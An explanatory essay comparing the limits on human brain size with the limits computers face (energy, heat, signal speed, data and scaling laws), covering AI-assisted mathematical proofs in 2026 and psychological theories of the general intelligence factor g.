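Selection may never have acted directly on intelligence. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a computer model in which females divide their energy among growing the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain lets them learn more skills, which bring in more food, but survival is constant and the number of offspring depends only on the number of mature egg follicles.

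Brains in the model still grew from *Australopithecus* size to modern human size. This happened when individuals had to find much of their food alone and when further learning kept bringing benefits, perhaps because they could learn from a store of shared knowledge. Under those conditions, mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to increase fertility, so selection for fertility enlarged the brain. Once brains reached modern size, slightly smaller ones would have raised fitness a little.

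The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but the researchers chose some of its settings to fit those sizes. For two of the species, the path to the final size is unrealistic. The model also assumes there was no direct selection for intelligence, so nobody in it survives longer by being clever. Still, it shows that brains could have tripled in size without such selection, so their growth is weak evidence of a steady push for intelligence.

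### Intelligence and extinction

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz questions whether general intelligence is a good evolutionary strategy. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and to eat a wide range of food, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer at a time. Humans have also created new dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

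The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it sets a group of species against a single species. Klotz grants that 300,000 years is too short to judge by, and that an intelligent enough species might deflect an asteroid. He also accepts that intelligence has helped people spread across the planet and reach a population of eight billion.

His argument is about how long species last, but selection within a species depends mainly on which individuals leave more descendants. According to another study he cites, larger-brained birds die at lower rates. A trait that helps individuals survive can spread even if it makes the species more likely to die out later. The slow reproduction of large-brained mammals could therefore have helped to stop human brains from growing, but the danger of a future nuclear war could not have.

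## Which limits computers escape and which they meet

Difficult births and long childhoods don't limit the size of computers. But computers need chips, electricity and data, and some of the problems engineers face in building larger ones resemble those of a large brain.

### Size, energy and heat

The size of a computer depends on money rather than anatomy. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), according to *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025). Carlsmith (2020) estimated that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, and judged that 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match human performance, given the right software. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second.

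| | Human brain | One H100 | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | about 10^15, very uncertain | about 10^15 | about 2 × 10^20 |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts | 140 megawatts, before cooling |
| Cycles per second | hundreds (a neuron's firing) | nearly 2 billion | nearly 2 billion |
| Top signal speed | about 120 metres a second | about half the speed of light on a circuit board, less within the chip | about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |

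On the middle estimate, a data centre like xAI's has the computing power of 200,000 brains but uses as much electricity as seven million brains. The comparison is very rough. If a brain performs only 10^13 operations a second, a hundredth of an H100 could match it using 7 watts, less than the brain uses. If a brain performs 10^17, matching it would take 100 H100s and 70 kilowatts.

Computers escape the brain's energy limit because they can draw on a power grid instead of a body, even if they use the energy less efficiently. But at the H100's efficiency, a machine about 25,000 times as large as xAI's would need all the electricity the world now generates. More efficient chips or more power stations would allow a larger machine, but both take years to build.

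Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An H100 gives off its 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, while a brain gives off 20 watts from 1,350 cubic centimetres of tissue. Engineers therefore have to space chips apart to leave room for fans or coolant pipes, and can't pack them into a solid block the way neurons fill a skull.

### Signal speed

A fast axon carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so two data centres in different cities could exchange signals with no more delay than the front and back of a brain. Most long axons are slower. A signal in a typical one might take 30 milliseconds to travel the length of a brain, and in that time light in a fibre could go farther than from London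 to New York.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated how large a brain or a machine could be if a signal had to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. With axons that carry signals at 120 metres a second, a brain could be a sphere 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about 80 times that of a human brain. An electronic system could be a little over 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet, with a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres.

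Such a machine would be well connected only by the standards of a brain. A chip completes about three million cycles in the 1.5 milliseconds that light takes to cover 300 kilometres, so it would wait a long time for a reply from the other end. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates how this limits size. If every part of a computer has to receive a signal from every other part within a nanosecond, the computer can be only centimetres across. One with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, nearly as large as the Earth, could complete only 25 such exchanges a second. Larger computers are still possible, but their parts have to do most of their work independently.

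Fast signals also don't guarantee fast thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, write that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands, perhaps billions, of times faster than people. But AISafety.info notes that to do the same computation in a millionth of the time, a computer must perform a million times as many operations each second.

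Reading from memory slows current language models down. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read all the model's active parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. An H100 chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second. If a model uses 50 billion parameters of one byte each, reading them takes 15 milliseconds, so the chip can produce 67 tokens, or about 50 words, a second for one user. The chip's cycles are millions of times faster than a neuron's firing, but the model produces words only about 20 times faster than a person speaks.

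### Wiring and communication between chips

In the brain, faster signals need thicker axons. Light travels about as fast in a thin optical fibre as in a thick one, and a single fibre can carry many signals at once in different colours, so computers largely escape this trade-off between speed and size.

Computers still have the problem that connections multiply faster than the parts they connect. Linking each of 200,000 chips directly to every other would take about 40 billion one-way links, so engineers keep most communication local, as in the brain. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same server, but typically only 50 to chips elsewhere in the building.

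This matters most in training. Each chip calculates how the parameters should change to fit its share of the data, and the chips then have to combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of changes is about 2,000 gigabytes, which would take 40 seconds to send at 50 gigabytes a second. Developers shorten the wait by dividing the model among many chips, so that each sends only a small part. In 2024 Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that moving data would still begin to waste a lot of the chips' capacity in three-month training runs of about 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest run up to then.

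### Lifespan and copying

A person has only a few decades to learn. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person would need about 900,000 years to take in ten trillion at the human rate.

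The blog post *Nurturing Superintelligence* argues that our ancestors also needed strong built-in assumptions about the world, because they had to survive while they learned. A machine that people protect could start with weaker assumptions and learn for longer. The post argues that weaker assumptions always do better given enough data and computing power.

Machines also escape the need to teach each new mind from scratch. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the next surgeon has to start again, but a developer can copy a trained model as a file. The computers that trained a model can also run many copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while producing a token takes two. The computing power used to train a model on ten trillion tokens could therefore produce 30 trillion, as many as 150,000 people together take in between birth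 and adulthood.

Each copy needs its own share of chips and electricity while it runs. The copies also have the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them may be no better than one at detecting a mistake.

### The scaling law for size and data

Developers use scaling laws to estimate how much more a larger language model can do. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew, and recommended using most of any additional computing power to make models larger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that models built this way had too little training data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of computing power for training, it outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

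Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. After "She lives in", many words could come next. A/N^a is the extra loss because the model has a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss because it has learned from a limited amount of text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

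L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Doubling the parameter count N divides the size term by 2^0.34, or about 1.27, which cuts it by 21 percent, from 0.083 to 0.066. The other two terms don't change, so the total loss falls by less than 1 percent. Halving the size term would take nearly eight times as many parameters, and even an infinitely large model would still have the 0.163 that comes from limited data. Making the model larger therefore helps little unless the data grows too.

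The constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and got different values, including 1.82 for E and about 0.37 for b. With their constants, Chinchilla's data term is about 0.075 instead of 0.163, so more data would help it less than the original formula implies. Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a 1 percent reduction in loss could come mainly from the hard ones, such as the next step of a proof.

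Later work has revised ideas about how best to use computing power. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models of ten sizes on puzzles that require a sequence of moves. At each size, more initial training kept improving results, and models with more of it still did better after further training on worked solutions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the computing power needed to use a model as well as to train it. If users will sample many answers to each question, it is better to train a smaller model on more data than the 2022 law recommends.

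### Training data as a bottleneck

Computing power has grown faster than the supply of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Some models' training data may already be approaching that total.

Patel argues that better data, rather than better learning, explains most recent progress. Companies pay experts to write examples and marking schemes for particular jobs, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, and each skill can take hundreds of experts. Models then train on the tasks hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He also cites as evidence that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train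 on them, but they can't copy the details of its training.

Developers can also have models produce their own training data. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the correct ones. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can check the result reliably. Reliable checking is far easier in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

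Some researchers think the need for so much data shows that current models lack something brains have. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several who have left large AI companies to look for other methods, but reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said developers would not reach human-level AI just by making language models larger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more than size.

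### Whether the brain is too large for its data

The brain may also be limited by data. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, argues that according to the 2022 scaling law, the human brain is already too big for the data it receives in a lifetime. If so, a wider birth canal would have made little difference to human intelligence. Cannell also points to whales and elephants, whose bodies barely restrict head size but whose brains still levelled off at roughly the same order of magnitude as ours in neurons and synapses.

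A rough calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance between data and model size was about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2,000 trillion tokens. A young adult has taken in 200 million, one ten-millionth of that. In their formula, doubling the size of this brain would lower the loss by 0.0015, while doubling its data would lower it by 0.34.

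But people learn from more than words. Zheng and Meister's estimate of a billion bits a second from the senses adds up to about 4 × 10^17 bits over 18 years of waking life. At 16 bits to a token, that is about 24,000 trillion tokens, or 12 times the number the rule gives. The brain is therefore far too large for its data if only words count, and somewhat too small if all sensory input counts. Much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so the useful amount of data probably lies between the two counts, but nobody knows where.

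Critics on the forum also doubted that a law fitted to language models applies to brains. Children learn to speak fluently from so few words that a language model trained on the same number would be barely coherent. Either the brain learns more from each word or its other experience helps a great deal, and in both cases the constants in the formula would be different. Still, the comparison has some basis. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes an influential theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, much as a language model learns by predicting text.

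Another objection is that the 20-to-1 rule describes how to divide a fixed amount of computing power. It implies that a brain with too little data should have put its resources elsewhere, but extra parameters still reduce the loss. The modest correlation between brain volume and IQ fits this, since among people with similar amounts of experience, those with larger brains do slightly better on average. The animals are weaker evidence, because food supply or a lack of selection for intelligence could also have kept them from evolving larger brains.

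If Cannell is right, premise 2 is mistaken because the bottleneck is experience rather than brain size. That would do little to help the case against superhuman machines, since a machine can learn from far more text than anyone could read. The supply of good data would then matter more than the size of the machine.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have spent more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. They have also let models reason at length before answering. Ord compared the returns to these two methods using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20 percent to 80, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from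 about 33 percent to 66. At that rate, going from 20 percent to 80 would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The early increases added little to the total computing power used for training because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of it. Ord calculated that once reinforcement learning makes up half the total, an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much computing power. For xAI, this would mean replacing each chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using as much electricity as the world generates in five years. He concluded that developers may be losing the ability to turn computing power into intelligence, because longer reasoning gives a model more time instead of making it cleverer.

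In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin. The figure came from a few points on charts that OpenAI had published with some of the numbers removed, and better training methods could change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while a later model needed only 5 million in December.

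Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve, on which performance improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, fitted the results better than the kind of law used for initial training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well such curves predict later results. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Up to step 200, the S-shaped curve and one with no ceiling fitted almost equally well. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the total computation. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving, while the other began to level off. Early results therefore can't reliably show how close a ceiling is.

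Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the training gave models new abilities or made them more reliable at what they could already do. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained models solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, so they had become more reliable over a narrower range. But the range widened on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed. One trained model's success rate there rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts.

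### Returns to longer reasoning

More reasoning helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let models use far more tokens than most tests allow. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved FrontierMath scores by an average of 12 percentage points, though the team used only 12 of its problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, also rose by 12 points when the limit went from 64,000 to five million. On a software engineering test, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

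*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers an explanation: extra reasoning helps most when a problem is neither too hard nor too easy for the model. A model that is too weak for a problem mostly repeats its failures, and one that can solve it easily doesn't need more time. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes how a model that reasons for long enough may even abandon a correct answer. *GIM* (2026) found no measurable improvement when GPT 5.4 Pro went from high to extra-high reasoning on tasks that combine several mental skills.

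Newer models generally make better use of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly continued to improve. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with far more reasoning than they used on any one task in training. This weakens Ord's distinction between time and intelligence, since models have gained the ability to use a long time well.

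Ord's wider point, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), is harder to answer. He writes that every kind of scaling brings steady gains only if inputs grow exponentially, and that such growth can't continue forever. Better methods can delay its end by getting more from each operation. Neither Ord's argument nor the scaling laws imply that the growth will end when machines reach the human level.

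### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for a barrier to machines at the human level, because generations of experts have worked on the same problems. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified the result. In August, according to Quanta Magazine, he released a paper written using Claude and announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that mathematicians can describe it consistently with complex numbers.

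The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It holds that all the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a simple set at the negative even numbers. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes follows mathematicians' estimates. That summer, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attempt a proof. The attempt failed, but Anthropic reported that it led to unintended progress on a related question about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a lower bound rose from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof.

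On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, after about six weeks of work with Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

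In his announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces, Alpöge wrote that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. One crucial suggestion from Claude was how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard said no human fully understood it yet.

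This is strong evidence that machines' own limits, such as power and data, do not hold them to the human level in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-open problems that people have solved with AI since September.

The proof supports premise 3, but it doesn't show whether brain size or another of the brain's limits held people back. Claude had learned from far more mathematics than anyone could read, and it could work through long arguments quickly and without tiring. Any of these advantages might explain its success.

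It also doesn't show that the problem was beyond human ability. Alpöge made important choices himself, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has drafted a different 940-page proof without AI, though he says it still has problems. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had already tried, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Alpöge and Claude's proof struck him at first as completely different.

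Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program like Lean can check an argument without waiting for an experiment or a human judge. Models can therefore practise on a huge number of problems and discard their mistakes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove major theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. It raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can't check a wedding plan, and the plan's flaws may not show until the wedding itself.

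## Whether human intelligence is one quantity

People who are good at mathematics usually do better than average on tests of vocabulary, memory and most other mental abilities. This pattern is the main evidence that human intelligence is a single quantity, and premise 4 of the brain-size argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can keep increasing. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what causes the pattern.

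### How g is calculated

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. According to Deary and colleagues, John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found the pattern in every one. Some of those studies came from researchers who had said they found no general factor.

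To calculate g, researchers give many people a varied set of tests and express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up all the weights would always increase the variation.

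Suppose three tests had these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mental rotation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Number series | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

The weighted sum that varies most is then

g = 0.58 × vocabulary + 0.51 × mental rotation + 0.63 × number series

Number series has the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two tests. The weighted sum, g, has a variance of 1.61. Each of the three tests has a variance of 1, so g accounts for 54 percent of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, no weighted sum could account for more than a third.

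*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share at 40 to 60 percent. Factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation tests have in common, gives lower figures. It would give 34 percent for the three invented tests. Cox and colleagues used it on their four short tests and found that g accounted for a third of the variance, although they had expected at least 40 percent.

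Two people can have the same g but different strengths. On tests of vocabulary, number series and mental rotation, someone who is one standard deviation above average at vocabulary and average at the other two has a g score of 0.58. So does someone who is 1.15 standard deviations above average at mental rotation and average at the other two.

Similar tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people have several independent abilities, but these turned out to correlate too. Most current models therefore have three levels, with single tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and the general factor, g, at the top.

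### Evidence for a general factor

The general factor, g, appears to depend little on which tests are used, as long as they are varied. Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which the general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at above 0.95, so people ranked nearly the same on each set. A set of only vocabulary tests, by contrast, would mostly measure vocabulary.

Intelligence test scores also predict school results, job performance and health. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. The correlation with job performance is moderate, and somewhat higher in more complex jobs. People who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death and of several major diseases over the following decades.

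Although g measures something lasting and important, it isn't necessarily a single thing inside the brain. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from facts such as income and education. Status can predict a lot, but it doesn't cause either. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is likewise an index of several specific abilities.

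### Gardner's and Gould's objections

In 1983 the American psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. Carroll's results are evidence against this claim for the abilities that tests usually cover, such as verbal and spatial ability, because these correlate. But intelligence tests rarely measure musical or bodily skill, so g may be less general than its name suggests. Even on ordinary tests, g accounts for only about half of the variation in scores.

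The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a different objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that g is a product of the mathematics, and that psychologists had mistaken a statistic for a real thing. Deary and colleagues reply that the method doesn't inevitably produce a general factor.

Each side is partly right. Once all the correlations between test scores are positive, a general factor follows by algebra, as Kovacs and Conway stress, so finding one adds nothing to what the correlations already show. But the algebra doesn't make the correlations positive. If people who were good with words tended to be bad at mental rotation, the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation might need some negative weights. The positive correlations are therefore a real discovery about people, and Gould's warning applies to what psychologists infer from them.

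### One underlying capacity

The simplest explanation is that every test depends on the same capacity. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, proposed that it reflects the speed of mental operations and is not itself a mental process like memory or perception. That speed would affect every ability, much as a computer's clock speed affects every program it runs.

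Nobody has found a physical property that matches g. The condition of the brain's white matter accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in g, and brain volume accounts for less. Brain injuries can damage spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. This is strong evidence against a single ability that people use for everything, but weaker evidence against Jensen's version of g, because an injury could destroy one region without slowing the others.

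Changes in test scores over time are also hard to explain by one capacity. Average scores rose during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Scores on tests of abstract patterns rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, but scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. Defenders of g can reply that specific abilities rose while g stayed the same.

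### Many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate without any common capacity. He supposed that the mind has a great many small, independent processes and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 100 processes and each test uses 40 chosen at random, two tests will share about 16. If a person's score is the sum of the processes a test uses, and all the processes vary equally, the correlation between the two tests will be

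16 / 40 = 0.4

Every pair of tests could correlate this way even if no single process were used in every test. David Bartholomew and colleagues concluded in 2009 that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's explanation from one based on a single capacity.

Other evidence counts against Thomson's version. Repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards should use many of the same processes, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Some narrow tests are closely related to g, even though they should use few processes. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, add that Thomson never said what the processes were, which makes his theory hard to apply.

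### Abilities that strengthen one another

Abilities could also become correlated as children grow up. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better ways of solving problems, which in turn make better use of her memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues argue in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that such mutual help is enough to produce the positive manifold. They compare the mind to a lake. Clear water helps plants grow and plants help keep the water clear, so a lake that does well on one measure tends to do well on others, though no single property makes it a good lake.

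Their model, known as mutualism, borrows an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

dx_i/dt = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i/K_i + Σ M_ij × x_j/K_i)

Here x_i is a person's level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant a_i sets the pace of growth, and K_i is the level the ability would reach without help, which depends mainly on biology. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

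x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij × x_j

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each ability had a limit, K_i, that averaged 3 and was independent of the person's other limits. Without mutual help, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When each ability helped every other with a strength, M_ij, of 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the results well. The average ability then reached 12, four times its level without that help.

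In this model, people can have a high g for different reasons. One person might have an exceptional memory, another a gift for language, and a third no serious weakness. If abilities strengthened each other only within small groups, the model would produce nearly independent intelligences like Gardner's.

Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning spreads so widely. Learning new words probably helps a child's reading much more than her ability to rotate shapes in her head. They still think mutualism may explain why related abilities form groups, and that it may contribute to g.

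### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway's explanation, process overlap theory, revises Thomson's. They agree with Thomson that tests use overlapping sets of processes, but think the overlap consists mainly of executive processes, which control attention. These include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong answer. Verbal and spatial puzzles both need executive processes, in addition to verbal or spatial ones. Someone who easily loses track of the goal will therefore tend to do badly on both.

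The theory gives the probability P that a person answers a question correctly:

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_D

p_l = e^(S_l) / (1 + e^(S_l))

S_l = a_l × [(θ_l1 − b_l) + (θ_l2 − b_l) + … + (θ_lC − b_l)]

D is the number of domains the question involves, such as verbal, spatial and executive, and p_l is the chance of meeting its demands in domain l. Each θ is the person's ability on one of the C processes needed in that domain. b_l is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a_l is how sharply success depends on ability.

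Within a domain, abilities are compensatory, meaning that a strong one can make up for a weak one. If a_l is 1 and b_l is 0, two spatial processes at 2.2 and 0 give the same 90 percent chance as two at 1.1. Across domains, abilities are non-compensatory, because the formula multiplies the chances. If a question needs three domains and a person has a 0.9 chance of coping with each, her chance of answering correctly is

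0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Suppose a test item requires executive, verbal and spatial processes all to succeed, and a person has an independent 90 percent chance of success with each. She would solve the item 73 percent of the time, and perfecting one process would raise that only to 81 percent. If her executive chance were 50 percent instead, she would succeed 41 percent of the time, and perfecting both of the other processes would raise that only to 50 percent. Her executive processes would then limit her performance, and differences in her verbal or spatial ability would hardly show in her scores.

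Several findings support the theory. Tests that require people to remember things while doing something else correlate with abstract reasoning at 0.72 to 0.85, much more strongly than most simple mental tasks do. The neuroscientist John Duncan asked people to watch one of two streams of letters and digits, then showed a sign telling them which stream to watch next. People who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test almost always failed to follow the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction afterwards, while people with above-average scores almost never failed. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment in which a second task made people worse at abstract puzzles if it occupied their control of attention, but not if it occupied only their short-term storage.

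Other results fit the theory badly. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed tests of 237 young adults. They separated general speed from three executive skills: ignoring distractions, switching between tasks and clearing outdated information from memory. These skills' correlations with abstract reasoning ranged in strength from 0.02 to 0.22, compared with 0.17 to 0.36 for general speed. This fits Jensen's proposal better, although Conway and colleagues argue that common tests of attention are too unreliable to measure differences between people well.

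The psychologist Phillip Ackerman objected that the theory neglects knowledge, education and verbal fluency. In one of his studies, scores on a test that involved filling in a text's missing words correlated at 0.62 with general ability but only 0.39 with working memory tests. Executive processes probably account for part of the positive correlation among mental tests, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for most of it.

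### Effects of a larger brain

The four explanations imply different ways that one physical change, such as a larger brain, could raise every ability. If all abilities depend on a single capacity, the change would have to improve that capacity. If that capacity is speed, a larger brain might not improve it, because signals would have farther to travel.

On Thomson's account, improving one process would help only with the tasks that use it. But a larger brain might provide more processes for every task, or improve all the existing ones.

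In the mutualism model, improving one ability helps the others slightly. With the simulation's values, raising the limit on one ability from 3 to 4 would raise that ability from 12 to about 13.1 and each of the other 15 from 12 to about 12.2. Raising all 16 limits by 10 percent would raise every ability to 13.2. A larger brain could therefore improve abilities broadly if it raised the limits on many of them at once.

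According to process overlap theory, better control of attention would help with a wide range of tasks, but only until another domain limited performance. For the person with a 0.9 chance in each of three domains, raising all three to 0.95 would increase her chance of success to 0.86, more than perfecting any one of them would.

A larger brain could therefore raise all abilities even if g is only a statistic, provided it improved enough of the parts. The positive correlations between abilities don't show whether it would. Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated people whose abilities did not help each other but had correlated biological limits, as might happen if those limits all depended on brain size. The correlations between abilities were again about 0.5.

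### Differences between people and between species

Because g describes how people differ from one another, a single mind has no g. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think and solve problems but would have no g because there would be nobody else to compare them with.

An ability that everyone shares can be essential and still contribute nothing to g. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle in which people have to notice the colours of triangles. Differences in colour vision hardly affect ordinary test-takers' scores, but people who see no colour would have to guess between three answers even if they worked out the rest of the puzzle.

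The ability to learn a language is one of the largest differences between people and chimpanzees, but it explains little of why some people score higher than others on intelligence tests, because nearly all adults can speak. A general factor calculated from human scores could therefore leave out much of what separates the two species. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice too, but that factor describes how mice differ from each other and does not put mice and people on a common scale.

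Correlations between abilities in people also don't have to hold for machines. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any of them and has no vocabulary.

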